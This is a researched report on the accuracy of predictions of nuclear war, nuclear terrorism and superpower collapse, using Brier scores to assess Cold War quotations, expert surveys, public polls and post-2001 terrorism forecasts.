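# How accurate have predictions of nuclear war, superpower collapse and world-order breakdown been?

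## What counts as a prediction of collapse, and how can it be scored?

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, and four years later the Soviet Union tested its own. The two superpowers, states with global military and political reach, spent the next four decades in the Cold War. Scientists, officials and ordinary citizens repeatedly predicted that it would end in nuclear war. It ended instead with the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991, which most experts had not expected. Since then people have forecast nuclear terrorism, American decline, the collapse of China or Russia, and the end of the rules and institutions that states built after 1945. Some now expect artificial intelligence to upset the balance among states abruptly. Whether this record is bad depends largely on what we count as a prediction.

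### The events

Researchers have defined nuclear war differently. *Framing the Questions*, Scouras's survey of attempts to estimate the risk, counts any detonation other than a test, deliberate or accidental, anywhere in the world. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports a narrower question from 1997 about how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat against a military or civilian target, excluding warning shots. A warhead that blew up by accident in its silo would count under the first definition but not the second. From here on, nuclear war means the use of at least one nuclear weapon in combat. Many Cold War forecasters meant a full exchange between the superpowers, so their predictions should be scored against that event.

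A superpower falls when the state breaks up or drops out of the leading rank within about a decade. Steep decline short of that is harder to define, because a forecaster has to choose a measure, such as military spending or share of world output, before anyone can check the prediction. World order is the distribution of power among the leading states, with the borders, alliances and institutions that rest on it. Order collapse is an abrupt change, within about a decade, that removes a leading power or the main rules and institutions among states. The end of the Soviet Union was both a superpower's fall and, on this definition, an order collapse. A prediction of any of these events is a discontinuity claim, which means a claim that a trend or system will break sharply instead of continuing or changing gradually.

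Tetlock and colleagues use the "clairvoyance test" to check a question's wording. A question passes if someone who already knew the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the international order collapse by 2035?" fails. Their question about secession does better, because a breakaway territory counts only if at least one other state recognises it. Settling a forecast by a stated test at a stated date is called resolution.

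### Warnings, scenarios and the Doomsday Clock

A dated forecast commits its author to an event and a deadline. A warning is a conditional claim that disaster will come unless people act. If they act and no disaster follows, the warning may have been right, and if they don't act and no disaster follows, whoever gave the warning can attribute that to luck. A scenario describes how events could unfold, often in great detail, but leaves open how likely they are. An index of danger tracks how bad conditions look over time without predicting a particular event by a particular date.

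The best-known index is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that scientists from the American atomic bomb project helped found in 1945, has run the clock since 1947. On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board set it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The website still showed that time alongside the magazine's *November 2026* issue.

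The Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight cannot be converted into a probability. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the first clock, put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin's own history of the settings. Scouras points out that nobody has ever defined the scale, so we can't tell whether ten minutes to midnight is half as dangerous as five. The hand also moves too rarely to reflect a short crisis. It stayed at seven minutes through the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the Bulletin moved it back to twelve the following year. Since 2007 the setting has also covered threats other than nuclear war. The 2026 statement discusses lapsing arms treaties, climate change, AI and laboratory-made "mirror" bacteria, so the change from two minutes in 1953 to 85 seconds now does not mean that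 the board thinks nuclear war is more likely than it was then. Scouras does grant that the settings have followed the broad trends in the nuclear threat.

The Bulletin's editors have mostly not claimed to predict anything. In 1949 they told readers that they did not advise Americans "that doomsday is near". Kennette Benedict, who had just retired as the magazine's director, wrote in *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015, reposted by the site Transcend) that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool", and that catastrophe had not come because leaders had so far heeded warnings. That explanation may be right, but it could be given after any setting and any peaceful year, and nothing would count against it. People who present the Clock as nearly eighty years of failed predictions are scoring something that was never a forecast. The Bulletin did come close to a prediction in 1953, when it announced that "only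 a few more swings of the pendulum" separated Western civilisation from atomic explosions, but it gave no date.

### Scoring a probability

Once a forecaster gives a probability and a deadline, the arithmetic is simple. The Brier score is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who puts 90% on an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while someone who gave it 10% scores 0.01. The log score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, so lower is again better. The two scores treat moderate errors much alike and part ways over confident misses:

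| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Both are "proper" scores, which means forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose a scientist privately puts the chance of war at 10% but says 50% in public to wake people up. Her expected Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 she could expect if she said 10%. She may still think the exaggeration worthwhile, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

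A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If someone gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, that could be poor judgement or bad luck. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a person called 70% likely should have happened. But anyone can be well calibrated by always giving the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a set of comparable cases or years. Tetlock and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into calibration and refinement, which measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that did not.

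The base rate depends on the reference class, meaning the past cases chosen for comparison. In 1988 Tetlock asked forecasters about 21 possible new nuclear powers, mostly states with a past or current weapons programme or the means to start one. Three of them (India, Pakistan and North Korea) had become declared nuclear powers by 2006, a rate of 14%. Dividing the same three by all of the world's roughly 200 states gives a rate of 1.5%. Both rates are correct, and the choice of reference class matters even more for superpower collapse because there are so few cases of any kind.

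Very rare events are also hard to score. If a disaster strikes in one year out of a hundred, a forecaster who says 0% every January averages a Brier score of 0.0100 over the century, while one who says 1%, which is exactly right, averages 0.0099. That difference is too small to tell them apart. The log score does separate them, because it gives the forecaster who always said 0% an infinite penalty in the year of the disaster. Tetlock and colleagues avoid infinite scores by treating 0% as 1%, which is sensible but would give these two forecasters identical scores.

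Yes-or-no forecasts can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a predicted event that did not happen. A false negative is an event that happened though forecasters judged it unlikely or never considered it. A fair record has to count both, because a forecaster can avoid false negatives by predicting collapse every year, or avoid false positives by never predicting it. A forecaster who gave collapse a 30% chance over a decade in which it did not happen has made neither error, at least judging by that one case. Domain experts, who forecast events in their own professional field, may lean towards false positives. Tetlock and colleagues expected this of specialists in nuclear proliferation, reasoning that danger makes a specialism look important.

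A probability also needs a period. If p is the chance of an event in one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A risk of 1% a year gives a cumulative risk of 9.6% over a decade, 22% over twenty-five years and 63.4% over a century. People often get this wrong by adding the yearly risks, which gives 100% for the century, or by averaging them, which gives 1%. The same formula can convert a cumulative risk into a yearly one, so a forecast of a 50% chance of nuclear war within ten years implies a risk of about 6.7% a year. Theizable part of the real risk is concentrated in crises, so the yearly risk isn't actually constant, but assuming that it is makes it possible to compare forecasts that cover different periods.

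### "A serious possibility"

Most predictions of collapse are made in words rather than numbers, which makes them hard to score. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but an important reader had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, as quoted in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018). No attack came, so the prediction earns a Brier score of 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

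Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant, but much disagreement on other expressions. Vague expressions can have serious consequences. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

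In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are vague. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, part of a US government forecasting tournament. They scored the forecasts as given, then rounded each one to the midpoint of a coarse category and scored them again. They did this with two categories, to match phrases such as "we judge"; with three, to match low, moderate and high confidence; and with seven, to match the scales of likelihood words that intelligence agencies recommend. The table gives the average rise in the Brier score after rounding, with the median in brackets.

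| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562% (141.7%) |
| 3 categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 7 equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |

Superforecasters are generalists with a documented record of high accuracy in scored tournaments, defined here as the top 2% each year. Their percentage losses in accuracy from using a seven-word vocabulary look very large partly because their error scores were so low to begin with (the median was 0.032). Other forecasters lost little accuracy.

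The lowest of the seven categories matters most for predictions of collapse. Rounding turns every forecast from 0 to 14% into 7%, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of nuclear war and a one-in-eight risk become the same forecast. In that range, rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average but very slightly improved the median score across all forecasters, which suggests that most people's fine distinctions between small risks add little accuracy. People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the same precision may not be possible over ten or twenty years.

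### Old forecasts, and lists of them

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and mainly found that little can be learned from past exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say what would count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise, but there is no good data to check them against. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was seldom a plan to check their answers, so they had little reason to try hard. There is usually no baseline, such as a simple poll or an extended trend line, to show whether a correct forecast was difficult or trivial. Even where one method did better than another, the study design rarely shows why, and it is hard to know how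 far the results apply to other kinds of question. According to the review, Philip Tetlock's scored studies come closest to avoiding these faults.

Forcing verdicts on such predictions can produce errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, and its evaluators read each one as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the deep-space antennas that would be standing in 1985, but the evaluators marked it wrong by thirteen years because the antennas were already there in 1972. One remedy for vague questions is to name judges in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question about a disputed nuclear energy technology, with three physicists as a tiebreaking panel, but nobody did it for predictions about the fall of empires.

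The other problem is how people select the evidence. Open Philanthropy observes that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it is hopeless list a few that failed. Collections of failed alarms, such as the political scientist John Mueller's collection of nuclear predictions, contain misses because the collector was looking for them. Lists of people who foresaw the Soviet collapse contain hits for the same reason. Neither kind of list gives an accuracy rate, which would require counting all the predictions that comparable people made, including dull predictions of no change.

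A list of people who correctly predicted a collapse may be a poor guide to who has good judgement. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, a paper by the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. People who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, so they are over-represented among those who correctly predict a rare event. Suppose that 90 cautious analysts each predict a collapse 1% of the time, that 10 excitable ones each do so 20% of the time, and that neither group has any real insight. When a collapse happens, about 0.9 cautious analysts and 2 excitable ones will have predicted it. More than two thirds of those who were right will therefore be excitable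 analysts, whose next alarm deserves little attention. Real cases are less stark because some people who foresaw an upheaval had good reasons, but we need the rest of their predictions to tell who did.

From here on, this report scores only predictions that have both a date and a test. Where one is missing but the author's meaning is reasonably clear, a verdict is still possible, but it will be labelled a judgement. The Bulletin's line about the pendulum has no deadline, so it gets no score. Calling it wrong after more than seventy years seems reasonable as a judgement.

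## How did Cold War predictions of nuclear war fare?

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945 and the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991, so every unqualified prediction that someone would do so by a given date in that period was wrong. Such predictions are harder to count, because the best-known collection of them is part of an argument against them.

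In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) argues that fear of nuclear weapons has been excessive ever since Hiroshima, and that it has wasted money and inspired policies that were sometimes more destructive than the bombs. He collects alarming statements to support that case, so his book deliberately lists predictions that failed. He also trims some of the quotations. His preface says that a "distinguished pundit" called it a certainty in 1960 that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. The pundit was the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, and Mueller mentions only in a later chapter that Snow had attached a condition.

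The table starts from Mueller's quotations and adds two predictions from other sources. John F. Kennedy's words come from the Miller Center's transcript of his debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) provides the only expert probabilities in the table. They come from a survey for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military.

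| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Grew, American diplomat | 1945 | War with the Soviet Union is "as certain as anything in this world" | None | No such war. Wrong, as a judgement |
| C. P. Snow | 1960 | Some nuclear bombs will go off unless states restrict them | 1970 | None did. Brier score 1 |
| Herman Kahn, nuclear strategist | 1960 | A cataclysm, unless people think more seriously about strategy | 2000, perhaps 1965 | No cataclysm. Condition too vague to score |
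| John F. Kennedy, presidential candidate | 1960 | Ten, fifteen or twenty nations will have a "nuclear capacity" | End of the 1961–65 presidential term | Five had tested a bomb. Wrong if "capacity" means bombs |
| John McCone, CIA director | Before China's 1964 test | Nuclear war "almost inevitable" unless a much stronger Western alliance meets the Chinese threat | None | No war. Wrong, as a judgement |
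| RAND panel (median) | 1964 | 10% chance of another major war in ten years, 25% in twenty-five | 1974 and 1989 | Neither happened. Brier scores 0.01 and 0.06 |
| Nuclear scientist quoted by the writer John McPhee | 1974 | A deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years | None, but a rate | None by 1991. Wrong, as a judgement |
| Hans Morgenthau, political scientist | 1979 | The world is moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war | None | No war. Wrong, as a judgement |

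### Certainties and escape clauses

Snow's forecast is the clearest miss. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he wrote, and he called this a certainty, so he gets the worst possible score on either measure. His forecast was conditional on the arms race continuing and accelerating. The race did continue, and each side went on to build more than a thousand intercontinental missiles, so I see little reason to excuse the forecast. A defender of Snow could say that the arms control agreements the superpowers signed after the Cuban missile crisis were the restriction he had asked for, but Mueller points out that they did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity.

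Kahn's warnings were conditional, so they get no score. He wrote that "we are not going to reach the year 2000" without a cataclysm, and maybe not even 1965, unless there was "more serious and sober thought" about strategy. He also thought it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. After 1960, strategists did a great deal of thinking and governments put some controls on the race. Kahn could therefore say that the world had taken his advice, and nobody could show that he was wrong.

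McCone's warning was also conditional, although Mueller's preface again leaves out the condition. The alliance did not obviously get much stronger, and France pulled its forces out of NATO's military command in 1966, two years after China's first test, but the war McCone thought almost inevitable did not come.

Morgenthau made no such qualification, saying of the coming war, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Neither he nor Grew, in 1945, gave a date, and undated predictions can't normally be proved wrong. But Grew had predicted war with the Soviet Union, so his prediction failed when that state ceased to exist. Morgenthau's failed too if he meant a war between the two superpowers, as anyone writing in 1979 presumably did.

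The 1974 estimate set no deadline, but its rate of one explosion every four or five years implied about four between 1974 and the end of 1991. If explosions came at random at that average rate, the chance of seeing none in those seventeen years would be about 3% at one every five years (e^(−17/5)) and about 1% at one every four (e^(−17/4)). The scientist could have been right about the rate, but only if the world was very lucky. The estimate also covered more than war, because a terrorist's bomb would have counted.

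Some early warnings of nuclear war were meant to frighten people rather than to forecast honestly. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described its purpose as "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". Another scientist held that the only dependable tactic was "the preaching of doom". Scoring such people's public predictions tells us little about their judgement. Mueller also repeats a joke that doomsayers should predict catastrophe five to ten years ahead, which is soon enough to frighten an audience but late enough for it to forget the prediction. He remarks that Snow seems to have understood this.

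### Too many nuclear states

Predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons were easier to check, because a nuclear test is hard to hide. In the debate with Nixon, Kennedy cited "indications" that ten, fifteen or twenty nations, including China, would have a nuclear capacity by the end of the next presidential term. He was right about China, but only five states had tested a bomb when the term ended: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

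The forecast looks better if by "capacity" he meant the ability to build a bomb. In 1963 the US Defense Department gave him a list of twenty potential nuclear countries, including Canada, Belgium, Switzerland and Australia. According to Mueller, only three of them (China, Israel and India) had acquired nuclear weapons by 2010. Officials could see who was able to build a bomb, but they overestimated how many would want one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrongly claimed in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted the temptation. Canada had resisted it, and its government had confirmed in 1946 that its military policy was non-nuclear.

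US intelligence agencies also thought in the late 1950s that there might well be sixteen nuclear-armed states by 1968. Snow expected China and "several other states" to have a stock of bombs within six years, and he too was right only about China. In 1963, as president, Kennedy moved his own dates later, predicting ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 "unless we are successful" in stopping the spread. There were at most seven in 1975, counting Israel's undeclared weapons and India's 1974 test. Perhaps people heeded the warning and their efforts to stop the spread worked, though Mueller doubts those efforts made much difference. Later forecasts that gave a probability for each country are much easier to score.

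### A panel that gave numbers

Gordon and Helmer's survey deserves more attention than any of the famous quotations. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, read a summary of the others' answers, and then revise their own. One of the survey's six panels covered war and its prevention, and each panel went through four rounds about two months apart. Eighty-two people took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Each panel returned only fourteen or fifteen questionnaires in an average round, so the figures for war come from a small group.

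The panel's median answers were a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and 25% within twenty-five, with escalation as the most likely cause. If "major war" means war among the leading powers, none had occurred by either deadline, and the log scores are 0.11 and 0.29. The two answers imply similar annual risks, about 1.05% and 1.14%, so the panel avoided the usual mistakes about cumulative risk.

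These good scores do not show that the true risk was about 1% a year, because a panel that said 0% would have scored even better. The two periods also overlap, so this is closer to one test than two. The survey shows that, four years after Snow announced a certainty, a group of experts who had to put numbers on the danger thought war in the next decade was unlikely. A book of quotations would give quite a different idea of expert opinion in the early 1960s.

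### The public as forecaster

In the spring of 1945, before the public knew about the atomic bomb, the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans whether they expected the United States "to get in another war" within twenty-five years. TIME reported that 36% said yes, another 23% expected one within fifty years, and 20% thought that the Second World War had been the last. Most people were too hopeful, since the Korean War began five years later.

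The same centre's General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, later used a similar wording. Seven times between 1973 and 1985, interviewers asked whether people expected the United States "to fight in another war within the next ten years" (the *uswar* question). Everyone who said yes in 1982, 1983 or 1985 was right, because the Gulf War came in 1991. Those who said yes in 1975, 1976 or 1978 were right if the invasion of Grenada in October 1983 counts as a war, but the invasion came too late for those who said yes in 1973. The question was about any war, so the answers don't measure fear of nuclear war.

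The public did badly on questions about a world war. Gallup's answers are the most useful because it asked for a probability. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993). The median answer was therefore at least 50%. Since no world war came in those ten years, that answer had a Brier score of at least 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the RAND panel's median over its own first decade. By 1989 only 29% of Americans put the chance at 50% or higher, and no world war followed that time either.

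The same paper used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare how likely people said nuclear war was with whether they were saving. Those who professed more fear were less likely to be saving, even after controls for demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This makes sense if they doubted they would live to spend the money. It is only a correlation, and some unmeasured pessimism could explain both, but it suggests that people meant their answers.

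Wording changed the results even among questions about a world war. In July 1989 the Associated Press and Media General asked 1,163 adults whether they expected another world war, and then asked those who did when they expected it. The Los Angeles Times' *49% of Americans Expect New War, Poll Says* reported that 49% expected one some day and 30% expected it within twenty years. The breakdown implies that about 17% expected it within ten years. The General Social Survey asked directly about "another world war" in the next ten years, and 29 to 32% said yes in 1989–90, according to a tabulation in *Will the U.S. Go to War?* (2019) on the blog Demo Memo.

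Those 1989–90 figures were the lowest in the General Social Survey's series. The share expecting a world war within ten years was 38% in 2000 and rose to 68% in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 2002 prediction had failed by 2012, though some respondents may have had the war on terrorism in mind, and their yes-or-no answers don't show whether they did. In 2018 the public was evenly split, and that forecast runs until 2028.

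The polls may not be a good gauge of what people believed, let alone of the danger. Mueller counts articles on nuclear subjects in a standard index of American magazines, and finds more than 400 a year in 1961–63, an average of 71 a year on nuclear and disarmament issues in 1972–78, and 665 in 1983. He concludes that fear rose and fell with political tension and had little to do with the size of the arsenals. Nehnevajsa (1987), in *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, found much steadier opinions. His index of how likely Americans thought a nuclear war was stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 across six surveys in twenty-four years. The share who called a nuclear attack likely or very likely rose from 28.7% in 1978 to 39.1% in 1987, but he reports no deadline, so we can't score these answers as predictions. Attention to the subject seems to have swung far more than people's estimates of the risk.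 Pollsters largely stopped asking about world war after 1963, when worry subsided, so the surviving record probably overrepresents the anxious years.

### People who expected the peace to hold

In 1983, the year of Gallup's 52%, the political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz called the probability of a world war "practically nil". They relied on deterrence, the idea that neither side would start a war likely to end in its own destruction. The defence analyst Edward Luttwak argued that year that terror of nuclear weapons had already produced "a durable peace", but he was explaining the past more than forecasting. Art and Waltz did make a claim about probability, but it can't be scored because they gave no deadline. Their judgement still looks far better than Morgenthau's, unless the world was simply lucky.

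Other sceptics doubted that there was much to deter. Bernard Brodie, who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence in 1946, decided in the 1960s that the Soviet Union was very unlikely ever to attack the United States or its main interests in Europe directly. He complained of a "cult of the ominous" among his colleagues. Mueller goes further, arguing that leaders who remembered the Second World War would have avoided a third even without nuclear weapons. If he is right, Art and Waltz made a correct forecast for the wrong reason.

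The best of these forecasts came from inside the government. While McCone was warning of nuclear war, Robert Johnson, a State Department official, wrote in several internal reports that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless it was under serious attack, and he expected it to avoid rash military action. China behaved much as he predicted. Mueller picked out Johnson's forecast because it was right and Snow's because it was wrong.

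In 1967, Mueller suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons "may have already approached a finite solution". India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built bombs over the next forty years or so, but South Africa gave its weapons up. Mueller was too optimistic, but much closer than Kennedy.

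## How have nuclear forecasts since the Cold War fared?

After the Soviet Union broke up, fear of war between superpowers gave way to fear that terrorists would buy, steal or build a nuclear bomb. That fear grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and several prominent people estimated the probability of nuclear terrorism by a given date. Fear of war between superpowers returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and this time forecasters with track records gave probabilities within weeks. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in an attack since 1945, so every forecast of an attack whose deadline has passed is judged against the same outcome.

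### Senator Lugar's experts

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. On average they put the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world, at 16.4% within five years and 29.2% within ten (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). The medians were lower, at 10% and 20%, because a few very high answers pulled up the averages.

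A 29.2% chance over ten years implies a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − 0.292)^(1/10), or about 3.4%. No attack came, so the average forecast has a Brier score of 0.292² = 0.085 and the median forecast 0.04. These scores are respectable because the group as a whole thought no attack was more than twice as likely as an attack. But four of the 79 respondents were certain of an attack, and they each score 1, the worst possible.

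The experts' average five-year estimate implies a risk of 3.5% a year, and the same annual risk over ten years gives almost exactly their ten-year estimate. Lugar was therefore wrong to write that they were "much more pessimistic" about ten years than about five.

The experts were more worried about other weapons. They gave average ten-year chances of 32.6% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 30.5% for a chemical one and 39.8% for a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of these attacks had occurred by 2024. Lugar also put the combined risk of any such attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but Booker and colleagues could not work out how he got those figures. The 70% forecast would score 0.49. Baxter,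 Booker and Scouras (2024), who traced citations of the survey for an appendix to the same study, found that one environmental group's headline misreported the figure as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism.

Lugar warned that the survey was not scientific. He and his staff had picked people they knew, and he was co-author of the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their own governments spent too little on non-proliferation, and none thought they spent too much. The journalist Carl Bialik argued at the time that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk. Tetlock and colleagues also expected this bias.

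Answers also clustered around 50%. For a nuclear attack within ten years, about 16% of the experts chose a figure from 50 to 59%, compared with about 1% in each neighbouring band. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. But if all thirteen experts in that band said exactly 50%, leaving them out would lower the average only from 29% to 25%.

The experts did much worse on the spread of nuclear weapons. Their median forecasts were two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006 and no other country has acquired one since, so the right answer was one for all three periods, or none for anyone who thought North Korea already had a working weapon. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, only three expected fewer than two. Kennedy had also predicted too many new nuclear states in 1960.

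Michael Krepon, an arms control expert who had answered the survey himself, revisited it in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible*, a December 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Four years had passed without any of the attacks, and he wrote that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to hold up. This criticism is too harsh on the nuclear estimate, since anyone who gives an attack a 16% chance expects it not to happen, but it is fairer to apply it to Lugar's combined figure. Krepon, borrowing from the political scientist Richard Betts, explained the pessimism by saying that the people interested in proliferation are those inclined to worry about it.

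### Betting on nuclear terrorism

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, has forecast nuclear terrorism at least three times. Mueller (2012), in *Terror predictions*, quotes him as expecting it against American targets before 2000 unless there was "a determined program of action". In his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), he judged that an attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not" on the current path. He then bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world by the end of 2014. He lost, and said he was happy to. Allison (2018), in an article also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, stood by the estimate and added a new one of at least 51% by the end of 2024, but no such attack had happened by then either.

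Other estimates were higher. William Perry, a former defence secretary, saw an even chance of a nuclear attack by 2010. Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in March 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was perhaps 20% a year, though it "could be 10 percent". In Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis calculated that a 20% annual risk means an 89% chance of at least one explosion in ten years (1 − 0.8^10). Lewis thought the true risk was about a tenth of Garwin's figure, because bomb material is so hard to get.

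Lewis also described a transparent model by Matthew Bunn, Allison's colleague at Harvard. Bunn supposed that two groups were capable of nuclear terrorism and that each had a 30% chance of trying to get bomb material in a given year, which makes 0.6 attempts a year. He gave each attempt about a 20% chance of succeeding, averaged over theft, the black market and help from a state. A group that succeeded had a 40% chance of turning the material into a bomb and, if it did, a 70% chance of delivering it. The chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn offered these inputs only as one plausible set.

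| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Implied yearly risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, 2004 | 50% | 2010 | 11% | 0.25 |
| Allison, 2004 | 51% | 2014 | 6.9% | 0.26 |
| Lugar's experts (mean), 2005 | 29.2% | 2015 | 3.4% | 0.085 |
| Bunn's example, 2006 | 29% | 2016 | 3.4% | 0.084 |
| Garwin, 2007, compounded | 89% | 2017 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Allison, 2018 | 51% | 2024 | 9.7% | 0.26 |

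Garwin's score of 0.80 assumes he meant 20% as a lasting yearly rate. But he spoke of "the next year", and a 20% forecast for a single year in which the event did not happen scores only 0.04. The forecasts in the table also cover overlapping periods, so together they amount to one or two tests of the same belief.

The forecasters were also not independent of one another. In *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, a 2008 Washington Times article, Allison supported his own estimate by citing Garwin, Perry, Bunn and the Lugar survey, and noted that Bunn's 29% matched the survey's average. Allison had been one of the survey's 85 respondents.

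### A prevented attack or a false alarm?

Allison defends his 2004 forecast partly by pointing out that a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads will often land tails, so a single decade without an attack tells us very little. He is right about that, but he exaggerates when he claims that it would take a lifetime of such decades to show he was wrong. After two of them, the evidence already favours, by nearly four to one, a sceptic who put the chance at 5% per decade.

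Allison also replies that governments may have changed the odds. His 2004 forecast assumed that they would carry on as before, but they did not. The number of countries holding material usable in a bomb fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine, which had enough for fifteen bombs, announced in 2012 that all of it had been removed, two years before Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings. The United States and its allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. Allison weighs these gains against North Korea's growing arsenal, Pakistan's small battlefield weapons and the collapse of US–Russian cooperation on nuclear security in 2014.

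After weighing all this, he still gave the next decade the same 51%. If so much work had not improved the odds, prevention does not explain why the first decade was quiet, which leaves luck. The decade from 2015 was just as quiet, which counts against another explanation he could give, that the danger fell before 2014 and then rose again.

Failed attempts to get bomb material would be the best evidence of whether a predicted nuclear attack was prevented or the warning was a false alarm. Bunn's numbers imply about six serious attempts in a decade, of which only about one in eighteen would end in an explosion, so counting attempts tests the model much faster than counting explosions. If investigators had uncovered half a dozen attempts that guards or border police stopped, prevention would be a good explanation for the lack of an attack. If nobody was trying, the forecasters had overestimated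 the number of attempts, which is the first step in the model. Allison mentions al-Qaeda's nuclear programme, and surveillance footage of a Belgian nuclear research site that police linked to Islamic State. Those show that terrorists were interested, but the foiled plots he names, such as the underwear bomb of 2009, were conventional. The lack of known foiled nuclear plots is evidence against him, but it isn't conclusive, because governments may have kept a near miss secret.

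In 2006 the Center for American Progress surveyed more than a hundred foreign policy experts, and 79% thought another attack in the United States on the scale of 11 September was at least somewhat likely by the end of 2011, according to Mueller. None came, and securing uranium cannot explain the absence of large conventional attacks. Either counterterrorism worked very well against every kind of plot, or experts overrated what terrorists could do. Allison himself suspects that poor organisation was the terrorists' great weakness, and he doubts that analysts understand the problem.

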